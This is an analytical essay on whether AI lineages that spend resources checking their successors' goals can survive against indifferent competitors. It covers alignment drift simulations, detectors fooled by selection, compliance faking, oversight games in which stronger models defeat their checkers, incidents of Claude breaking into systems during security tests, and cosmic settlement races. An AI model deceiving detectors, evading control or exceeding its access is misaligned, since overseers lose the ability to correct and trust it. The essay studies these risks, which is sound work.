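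Christiano's questions expose a gap in the story of the two cultures, but the gap is easier to fill for lineages of agents. The indifferent lineage gets ahead by skipping checks, which is close to the first candidate on the list. Christiano expected the cost of preserving human values to be extremely low unless it proved difficult to align a single AI with a single user. Whether many small advantages add up to a large one therefore depends on how long that difficulty lasts and whether anyone intervenes first, as Carl Shulman expected governments to do.

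#### Harder, or only slower?

Another participant suggested that the disagreement might be about how hard the check-ins are. If one team can check in successfully within a couple of days, the executive starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch believed. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort it took to train the system, Christiano's description is more accurate. The participant guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still become uncompetitive.

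The cost recurs in both cases, but different things would reduce it. A lineage needs better theory if checks become harder. Theory may not help if checks stay easy, because the problem is then the pace of competition. A two-day check takes up about 2% of a three-month generation and 29% of a one-week generation. A lineage with this problem needs its rivals to slow down or a way of checking successors that doesn't delay the next design.

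### Tests that stop working

Even a quick test may stop being useful, because repeated testing selects for the faults it misses. Suppose a test passes every faithful design and catches 99% of unfaithful ones. If half the candidate designs are faithful, a design that passes has a 99% chance of being faithful. But if only one candidate in a thousand is faithful, about ten unfaithful designs pass for each faithful one, and the chance is 9%. A second test that is just as accurate and misses different faults would raise that chance to 91%, but repeating the first test would not raise it if the same faults escape every time.

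*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) explores the related hypothesis that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment, so long as they use fixed and unreliable measures. In the paper's opening scenario, an agent with long-term memory keeps developing new values as its memories grow. Its developers use lie detectors to find the changes and retrain the agent until the detectors stop firing. Each correction works a little less well than the last, because the developers correct only the changes they can detect.

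One simulation of goal preservation starts with 10,000 aligned agents. Each agent has a fixed probability of becoming misaligned in any step, and its misalignment is either detectable or undetectable. After every step, the simulation replaces the detectably misaligned agents with aligned ones. The new agents' probability of misalignment and its detectability come from the population that remains after the removal.

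The share of aligned agents fell, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly tend to be caught early, so the survivors drift more and more slowly. After k steps, most remaining agents take more than k steps to drift, so the chance of drifting in step k falls roughly as 1/k. These chances have an infinite sum, just like a cost of 10% divided by the generation number, so undetected misalignment keeps accumulating, but ever more slowly. When few agents in the starting population drifted slowly, much more misalignment became established before the process slowed down.

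A second model, of gradual training, has only four adjustable numbers, which represent the system's capability, its alignment, and the bias and variability of a detector that measures alignment. Training rewards capability and measured alignment, and occasionally lowers true alignment slightly. Whenever the detector picks up the damage, training restores some alignment but also makes the detector slightly more likely to overstate alignment. Eventually the system can be more than half misaligned while the detector shows perfect alignment.

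The result changes if fooling the detector also makes the system less capable. Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for biasing the detector, and alignment no longer fell to zero. Such a penalty might arise in practice if a lie detector relies on the same internal representations that a system needs for writing code, because distorting them would make the system worse at its work. A careful lineage could look for tests with this property, which might remain reliable for many generations even if imperfect.

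Clymer and colleagues guess that their hypothesis will prove either false or harmless. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, drifted little when they trained it on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged alignment. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. They also point out that AI systems can help build better detectors, so detection might improve faster than new faults appear. A lineage that relied on this would have to keep improving its detectors.

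#### Renewing the tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, compared fixed tests with tests that change. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for how much it improves the model's score on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores have more descendants. The simulations have five levels of complexity, with 50 runs for each setting.

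The share of deceptive beliefs in the final population depended on how closely the scores tracked true value. It fell from 35% when the two were unrelated to zero when they matched perfectly. In a more complex version with three clusters of beliefs, a tenth of the available beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, but 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, since some beliefs from the other clusters also meet the definition of deceptive.

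Random changes between generations made the tests much less informative. Under strong selection, these changes raised the models' average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with these changes present, stronger selection made the models slightly more harmful, lowering their average true value from −0.058 to −0.083.

Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell by 0.060. Improving the evaluators over time, so that scores tracked true value more closely, reduced the proportion of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the models' scores. Combining changing tests, improving evaluators and random variation worked best. This reduced the proportion of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value by 0.122, while scores stayed about the same as with a fixed test.

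This supports the view that a lineage would have to renew its tests, though with two reservations. Eicher did not try the three measures in pairs, so it is unclear which combination matters. The simulation also assumes that evaluators improve, without counting the resources this would take. Renewal would be an ordinary recurring cost if each improvement were as hard as the last, but the cost might shrink if better evaluators made the next improvement easier.

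Harsher penalties cannot replace better tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages that compete for resources while humans restrict those they judge to be selfish. When human judgment is imperfect, genuine compliance spreads only if penalties are moderate. Selfish behavior remains worthwhile if penalties are too weak, and faking compliance or evading control becomes worthwhile if they are too strong. If the restrictions end and nothing else rewards good behavior, the alignment they produced gradually erodes.

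The agents in these models change without foresight, whereas a careful lineage would plan its changes. But a lineage with many members may contain some that would gain by departing from its goal. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates an economy of AI agents whose principles govern how they trade and how much they give to humans. Selfish variants that give less soon replace populations that begin with simple altruism. Principles that restrict trade with selfish partners might prevent this, but someone has to enforce them. A lineage might therefore need to keep devoting resources to enforcement among its own members, even in periods when it builds no new designs.

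## What current AI development shows about the cost per generation

AI companies already build successors deliberately, so they can provide some real figures to replace the invented ones. When a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains a new model, that model takes over much of the previous one's work, including a growing share of the research used to develop the next model. The company also spends time, money and computing power on making the new model behave as intended.

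Current AI development only partly resembles a lineage of agents. People still choose the goals they want a model to have and decide whether to use it, even when they rely on AI for much of the checking. Too few generations have passed to tell whether the cost repeats forever or slowly fades. Unlike a bare replicator, a company also depends on customers, investors, employees and governments, any of whom may reward it for being careful.

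Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example of such a reward in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many people join the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually become more interested in the practice themselves. Carefulness therefore brings Anthropic staff it might otherwise lose, which offsets part of the expense. A lineage competing with indifferent agents might gain nothing from a good reputation.

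### Two delays at Anthropic

Amodei announced two delays in a November 2026 essay. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model more capable than existing ones, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The company also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei wanted the extra time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

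The 14-day wait is the closest real equivalent to a careful agent's delay between finishing its successor and letting that successor work on the next one. Its stated purpose is to limit how fast AI can accelerate its own improvement, but it delays the company just as a check on the successor would.

Amodei would like every leading developer to wait much longer, 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic should accept long waits whatever its rivals do. The gap between 14 and 60 days is roughly what one would expect from a careful competitor whose rivals do not have to wait, though Amodei also describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first step.

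#### The loss per doubling

How much 14 days matters depends on how fast models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 110 days.

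If a developer trains one frontier model per doubling and makes no progress during each wait, each doubling takes 124 days instead of 110, a delay of about 13%. By the time the developer completes ten doublings, a rival that never waits is about 1.3 doublings ahead, and its models can handle tasks 2.4 times as long.

The doubling time is fairly reliable, though the time horizons themselves are much less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling time, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and it changed by less than 10% in every variation. That would put the delay between about 12% and 14%.

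But 13% is an upper bound for a developer on this schedule, because the wait stops only part of its work. Researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, and use the new one for safety research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If AI explained all of the increase, a developer that gave up AI assistance completely for 14 days would work at about half speed and lose roughly seven days. A developer that gave up only the newest model should lose less, at least until each new model speeds up research far more than its predecessor did.

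#### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

Two forecasts estimate the effect of such delays as AI development accelerates. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presents estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), a forecast about artificial superintelligence (ASI), uses the same group's model, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

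| Restriction | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
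| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Häggström adds up the waits. If six more generations remain before AI escapes human control, and nothing happens during the waits, they add 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that because, they explain, research continues with the best model already in use.

The pretraining delay loses even less, only about 5% to 7% of its 42 days. A pretraining run that starts in January instead of November can use whatever researchers have discovered in between, so it produces a better model. The developer goes without a new model for six weeks but keeps the research done in that time. It permanently loses mainly the help that the missing model would have given its researchers in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the estimate.

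Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay in releasing a better product uses up almost half of the lead. He and Lifland can both be right, because he was discussing the company's position in a race and Lifland's figure concerns the date at which AI becomes dangerous. A lineage would have to consider both, since it earns less without its best successor even if its research hardly slows down.

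#### Which delays will recur

The pretraining delay could be a one-time cost. According to Amodei, it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and repairs like these can protect later models too. But if every generation needs a higher standard than the last, there will be more such delays.

The 14-day wait is designed to recur, and it takes up a larger share of development time if development accelerates. If time horizons came to double every five weeks, 14 days would be 40% of the doubling time instead of 13%.

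The wait may also have to get longer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum that starts at 10 days and might increase to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that arise when many copies work together or a model keeps memories for a long time. At the present doubling time, the wait would grow from 9% of a doubling period to 82%. The proposal would let developers keep training a model while they test an earlier snapshot, so some of the checking would overlap with other work.

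### What safety training does to performance

In the first large experiments on what Leike called the performance tax, researchers could recover most of the lost performance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that InstructGPT did worse than the original GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training data into the new training greatly reduced these declines. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that similar training harmed small models but improved the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on some tests, which could be taken to suggest that the problem would disappear as models grew.

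The loss of ability from safety training reappeared with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. When the training examples were short refusals, the share of harmful answers fell from about 60% to under 1%, but accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points. When the examples included some reasoning, accuracy fell by only 7 points, but about 31% of the answers were still harmful. The model received safety training only after it had learned to reason. A developer that combines safety and reasoning training from the start may lose less accuracy, so these figures probably overstate the loss in the best current models.

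Safeguards outside the model now need much less computation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a second version that needed about a fortieth of the computation of a baseline filter and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But these filters only block certain content, so they can't distinguish a faithful model from an unfaithful one that gives the same answer.

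Some safeguards use resources whenever a model runs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how well one model can detect another's misbehavior by reading its chain of thought. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one's ability, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. The researchers call this a monitorability tax. A lineage that kept its successors readable in this way would need the extra computing power for as long as they ran, not only when it built them.

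So far, the loss of performance seems to shrink as developers refine a method and return when they adopt a new kind of model. Two kinds of model are too few to establish a cycle, but we would expect one if lessons about one kind transfer poorly to the next. None of these studies measured how much safety training slows a leading model's work on its own successor, which is the most important loss for a lineage.

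### Checking models that keep improving

Developers find it harder to establish a model's goals than its capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than sixty pages to the risk that the company's models are misaligned in high-stakes work. It argues in part that experience with earlier Claude models suggests severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This is a form of amortization, because checks on past models also count as evidence about later ones.

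The report also lists reasons why experience with earlier models might be a poor guide to new ones. A model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic therefore supplements that experience with evidence about how it trained the new models and a fresh assessment of their alignment. It has to produce both again for later models.

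Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report and not testing the models themselves. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

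A safety argument based on models' limited abilities stops holding as those abilities grow. Developers will then need better evidence about the goals of each more capable generation, and current methods may be unable to provide it. It may also be unclear when the old argument has stopped holding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

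Tests of ability also need to be replaced as models improve. In March 2025, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, METR was using new, harder tasks, on which the best models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Measuring how long skilled people take on such tasks requires far more human labor than it did for hour-long tasks.

Methods for measuring dangerous goals are even less settled. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a high score may show only that the model was trained to do well on the test, which is how repeated selection comes to favor faults that the tests miss.

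Cotra also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. It matters for the theory that both companies did this, because if two competitors lose the same amount of time, neither gains on the other, and even a large cost causes no selection between them.

#### Reading millions of transcripts

Reading what models have done, which is one part of checking them, now takes little effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search that year for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led to three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident in that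 set.

The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person who worked 2,000 hours a year and spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years to read them all.

Still, the company knew to look for the web addresses and other traces that a model leaves when it breaks into an outside system. A slight shift in a model's goals may leave no traces. When Claude reviews Claude, there is also the danger, described by Catalini and colleagues, that the reviewer has the same blind spots as the system it reviews.

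#### When the checker is weaker

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined how checking a model gets harder as it becomes more capable than its checker. They treated oversight as a game in which a weaker model tries to catch or control a stronger one. Each model has a score for general ability and a score for each game. Both use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of the points.

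The four main games were Mafia (in which players try to identify hidden enemies through conversation), a debate, a search for a flaw deliberately planted in computer code, and a war game. The researchers modeled skill at each game as flat while an AI model is too weak to play, rising in a straight line as its general ability increases, and flat again once it can improve no further.

They then used these results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker for the next. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the following chances of success:

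| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Planted flaw in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The chances declined further for stronger systems. These figures apply only if a successor is hostile, because the stronger model in the games always tries to defeat its overseer. A faithful successor would not, so the figures don't estimate how often a lineage would lose its goals. Even with debate's 51.7% chance, a lineage that faced a hostile successor in each of ten generations would have only about a 0.14% chance of containing all ten. Smaller steps would improve its chances but require more generations.

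Present evidence suggests that the cost of identifying a new model's goals is rising, even though the mechanical work of reading its output now costs much less. It is unknown whether that cost is rising faster than developers' resources, because none of these sources compares the two.

### Proofs that need far less labor

Formal verification also takes much less work than it used to. It means proving mathematically, in a form that a computer can check, that software has a stated property. A standard example is the verification of seL4, an operating system's kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) puts the work at about 20 person-years. About nine went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and eleven into the proof for this particular kernel. The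 team expected that verifying a similar new kernel would take six. By that estimate, the tools are a one-time cost, and the recurring cost falls by almost half for the second kernel.

AI has since reduced the human labor much further. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first found and fixed bugs.

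The 20 person-years cannot simply be divided by 123, because the seL4 proof showed that the whole kernel behaves as a detailed specification requires, while the new proofs cover narrower properties. One of them shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Still, few people would have attempted 123 such projects when each required years of expert work.

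A careful lineage could use proofs that take little work to produce to show, for example, that the software around a successor records everything the successor does or blocks access to certain equipment. The successor could write the proof itself, because a simple program can check that each step is valid, regardless of who wrote it. The lineage would still have to make sure that the proof was about the right property.

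None of this would prove what the successor wants. A memory error has an exact definition, so a proof can rule it out for a whole range of inputs at once, but nobody has a comparable definition of "wants paperclips" in terms of the numbers inside a neural network. One could prove that the program running the network multiplies the right numbers in the right order, but that would be true whether the network was faithful or treacherous. To prove what its successor wants, an agent would need a clear statement of its goal and a theory of minds, both of which it would develop according to the argument for a one-time cost.

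AI systems that do research quickly and cheaply might help to find both. Until they do, cheaper proofs will mainly reduce the cost of securing the software around a successor. Determining the successor's goals, which has been getting harder, will then account for more of the remaining cost.

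## Ending competition through defense

Even if checking a new design always takes substantial resources, a careful lineage can survive if the race for resources ends. Suppose that every star has an owner and that there is defense dominance, meaning that holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them. A lineage that spends 1% of its income on checking successors then keeps its stars, and after 1,000 generations it still has 99% as much to spend on everything else as an indifferent lineage with the same territory. In the product formula, where losses compound, spending the same 1% would have left it with 0.004% of all resources.

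The lineage's future then depends on how much territory it claims before the free territory runs out, and on whether it can keep what it has claimed.

### Racing first and spending later

In one thought experiment, two neighboring civilizations start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as quickly as possible. The Locusts don't necessarily win, even though any resources the Eudaimonians use for happiness can't go toward expansion. As in Christiano's argument from patience, the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies accessible to them, and only then turn to happiness.

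The Eudaimonians have to carry their goal with them. The fastest way to settle the universe is probably with self-replicating probes, which fly to a star, build more probes there and send them on. Each probe needs an AI system, maps of the sky and extensive technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to eventually produce happiness might add one part in a billion to this data. Because engines, fuel and factories weigh far more than data, the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts have traveled 10 billion light-years at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind and arrive less than four days later. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would make more difference than this delay.

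The instructions could leave out the goal and tell the probe to obey later messages that follow behind the frontier. A careful lineage could then launch before it had finished working out what it wanted, although anyone who could forge such a message could take over the probe.

The thought experiment also depends on territory being limited. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede so fast that only those within a few billion light-years are reachable, so the race ends when someone has claimed all of those. If free resources were unlimited, any difference in speed would eventually be decisive.

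### Burning resources for speed

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, described a much more wasteful race. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" toward other oases. Dust and cosmic rays destroy many seeds on the way. The growth of a colony's line from one generation to the next is

G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds the colonists launch and A is the number they have to launch for one to survive on average. If G is greater than 1 at the front of the colonization wave, some colonists can leave their oasis a little sooner, or fly a little farther, and pull ahead without dying out. Their descendants become the new front. This continues until G equals 1 and there is no more growth to exchange for speed. If colonists at the front launch a million seeds, they fly so fast and so far that on average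 only one survives.

The front moves at speed x/T, where x is the distance between successive landings and T is the time between them, including the stop at the oasis. A lineage that checks a new successor at every stop has a larger T, so it falls behind the front unless it gains something that makes up for the delay.

Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine behavior at the frontier. The Eudaimonians' plan weakens two of these assumptions. Digital copies can be accurate enough for the original values to survive the journey, at least as stored data, and the limited reach of any expansion gives selection less time. *Space races*, a more recent study of fast settlement, adds that selection is strong in Hanson's model because short distances between settlements mean many generations,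 while probes that fly directly to distant galaxies go through only a few.

In response to the thought experiment, Hanson accepted that patient colonists could end up with much of the resources left unburned, provided they started with a large part of the frontier and first raced as hard as everyone else. He added that this requires a lot of foresight and self-control. In his later paper, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argued that how our descendants behave at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

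In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind the front hurry to catch up, so the wave can leave behind large regions with vast unused resources. A slower, more careful lineage could settle these regions later, unless the faster colonists had left something to guard them. In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long.

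#### Why a locust is different

Carlsmith worries about "locusts", agents that could burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximizer would rather not do this, because it wants to make the galaxy into paperclips. Two paperclip maximizers could therefore agree to slow down, but nobody could offer a locust anything in exchange for slowing down, because it wants to burn the galaxy.

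The Eudaimonians would also burn a galaxy if the extra speed would win them two more. They stop when the galaxy they would burn is worth more to them than the territory they would gain, which happens more often as the universe fills up. From then on the locusts are faster and take some of the Eudaimonians' share, but by their own values the Eudaimonians lose less than they would by continuing to race.

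An indifferent agent wants its successors to have power, and a burned galaxy gives them none, so it is not a locust. It could make the same agreements as a paperclip maximizer. However, it does nothing to stop its successors' goals from drifting, so some successors might become locusts, which would have an advantage at the frontier.

### How small differences in speed divide space

A lineage that travels 1% more slowly than a rival can end up with almost no territory. Suppose that two lineages leave the same planet on the same day, send probes in every direction and keep whatever they reach first. The faster one arrives first everywhere except where its probes have an accident or never go, so the slower one gets only those places.

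A head start helps the slower lineage up to a certain distance. If it leaves t years early and is slower by a small fraction g, it arrives first within a distance of about

d ≈ vt/g

where v is its speed in light-years per year. Near the speed of light, a lineage that is 1% slower and leaves a year early gets everything within about 100 light-years. If it is slower by only one part in a trillion, leaving four days early is enough to win everything within 10 billion light-years.

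Starting from a different place also helps the slower lineage, because it is closer to the stars on its own side and reaches them first, until the faster lineage has had enough distance to catch up. The slower lineage's territory is roughly a sphere with a radius of about D/(2g), where D is the distance between the starting points and g is the fractional difference in speed. The faster lineage goes around the sphere and takes everything beyond it. If they start 10 light-years apart and differ in speed by 1%, the radius is only 500 light-years.

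The table gives the slower lineage's share if both lineages start on the same day, 10 light-years apart, and can reach everything within 5 billion light-years. It assumes constant speeds and accounts for the expansion of the universe only through that limit.

| How much slower the lineage is | Its share of the territory |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 50% |
| One part in 10 billion | 48% |
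| One part in a billion | 31% |
| One part in 100 million | 0.1% |
| One part in a million | 0.0000001% |

The Eudaimonians' handicap of one part in a trillion could be 100 times larger and still make little difference. But if it were 10,000 times larger, they would lose almost everything.

Sending probes in a different direction protects the slower lineage only if the faster one doesn't send probes there too. A faster lineage with enough probes can cover the whole sky, so dividing the sky by direction works only if the lineages agree to it or the faster one has too few probes.

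#### A common top speed

Both lineages may also approach the same limit, the speed of light, near which each further gain in speed takes much more energy. Accelerating a probe to 99.99% of the speed of light takes about three times as much energy as accelerating it to 99.9%, and makes it only 0.09% faster. By the table, even that advantage would be decisive, so the slower lineage is safe only if something else, such as damage from dust, holds both to practically the same speed.

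If the speeds are equal, the date of departure decides. Suppose that the lineages start D light-years apart and travel at nearly the speed of light, and that the careful one leaves t years late. Its share of distant territory is then

(1 − t/D)/2

With D = 10, a lineage that launches a month late gets 49.6%, one that launches five years late gets 25%, and one that launches ten years late gets nothing, because its rival's probes arrive before it has launched any. For lineages that start on the same planet, D is practically zero, and the one that leaves second loses everywhere.

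Accidents make this less severe. If arrival times vary by ten years because of damage, detours and repairs, a lineage that leaves a month late still has an almost even chance of reaching any particular star first. In a race between AI lineages from Earth, this randomness might protect a careful lineage better than the geometry does.

All of this helps a lineage only if it settles space, because otherwise it has nothing there to defend. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that friendly AI systems might work for police forces, armies or governments whose mandates do not include settling space.

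### Whether checking slows a probe at all

Probes that carry a finished design need not slow down to check their successors. They only make exact copies of themselves, so the lineage can check the design once, before the first launch. This delays departure, but the delay does not grow with distance.

A lineage that travels 10 light-years at a time and spends a month checking a new design at every stop would make 500 million stops over 5 billion light-years, delaying its arrival by about 42 million years. If it instead checked one design at home and copied it from then on, the delay would be one month.

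However, rivals may keep improving their designs. A probe that leaves ten years later but flies 1% faster overtakes the earlier one after about 1,000 light-years. A lineage that launches a finished design too early therefore loses to a later and better one, but if it keeps improving its design, it has to keep checking it. Copying a finished design is safe only close to technological maturity, when later designs are hardly any faster. Hanson's model assumes that technology no longer changes.

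Hanson found two cases in which the best strategy is to wait until growth at home slows down, so there may be less reason to hurry. He suggested that colonists with the values that a race to colonize selects for would not leave our solar system until then. Waiting gives a careful lineage more time for its checks, but it also means that most of the redesigning happens at home, where the lineages still compete and a recurring cost still compounds, so a lineage could lose most of its share before the first probe departs.

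The probes may also need new kinds of minds at their destination, for example to run an economy around an unfamiliar type of star. A careful lineage can postpone creating these minds until it has claimed the territory. If defense is easy, rivals cannot then exploit the delay, so the lineage can do the most difficult checks when waiting does the least harm.

### Whether settled territory stays settled

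Both the thought experiment and Hanson's model assume that whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The critic who argued with Christiano about unchecked evolution objected that agents can still spread through violence or mimicry after everything has an owner. If he is right, a lineage that uses fewer resources to check its successors can put the rest into weapons, and competition continues even after every star is claimed.

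The most detailed recent analysis of the violent case is by Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagines a war between two equally matched civilizations, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has every technology that known physics allows. He considers three kinds of weapon:

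- Lasers arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim at where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that change course at random.
- Projectiles at nearly the speed of light can steer toward moving targets. At 90% of the speed of light, however, the defender may have more than 250,000 years of warning. It only has to push them slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching them.
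- Invasion ships have to slow down on arrival. Their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years, and they would face an enemy with all its industry nearby.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain. A paperclip maximizer would get more paperclips by staying in its own galaxy. In *War in space*, Wiblin infers that the first wave of settlement, which might take only a few million years, therefore largely determines who owns what for the rest of time.

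An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, objects that the lasers would spread out far more than Millidge allows. His own figures support this. He estimates that a telescope would have to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to make out a kilometer in Andromeda. The same optical limit applies to focusing a beam, so hitting an area 300 kilometers across at that distance would take a laser array about 50 million kilometers wide, while Millidge mentions thousands of kilometers. Correcting this mistake strengthens his conclusion, because the attacker's lasers have to work over millions of light-years and the defender's only at short range.

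#### The conditions of a good defense

The result applies to neighbors with equal technology that expect an attack. Millidge thinks a young civilization that keeps its industry around stars could be destroyed by a first strike using few resources. He considers attack and defense much more evenly balanced within a single galaxy, because attackers can aim more easily when their information is only years or centuries old. He expects short wars early in a galaxy's history if several groups of settlers arrive at about the same time. Competing lineages from Earth would be in this position, and their first contest would be within one solar system.

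Studies of present-day military competition are less reassuring about such short distances. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favors whoever seizes the initiative, and that even defenders must counterattack immediately. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman attributes attackers' advantage to better military technology, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking of objects in orbit, though he thinks the United States could offset it by investing in defense. Both papers concern rival states near Earth, where there is little warning of an attack. They provide little evidence about conflict between galaxies, but a careful lineage has to survive this period before it can benefit from the distance between galaxies.

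Gwern's *Colder Wars* goes further, arguing that mutual deterrence would fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Whether this is compatible with Millidge's analysis depends on how much a first strike can destroy. A first strike against a civilization spread over billions of moving habitats would leave most of them intact.

According to Millidge, however, spreading out wastes some energy, and it slows thought because the fastest and most powerful minds have to be compact. If all lineages bear these losses, none gains on the others. But dispersal may be harder for a lineage that tries to preserve its goal than for one that doesn't, because it has to keep billions of habitats faithful to that goal while messages between them take years or centuries. A habitat could drift for a long time before the others noticed.

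#### How confident to be

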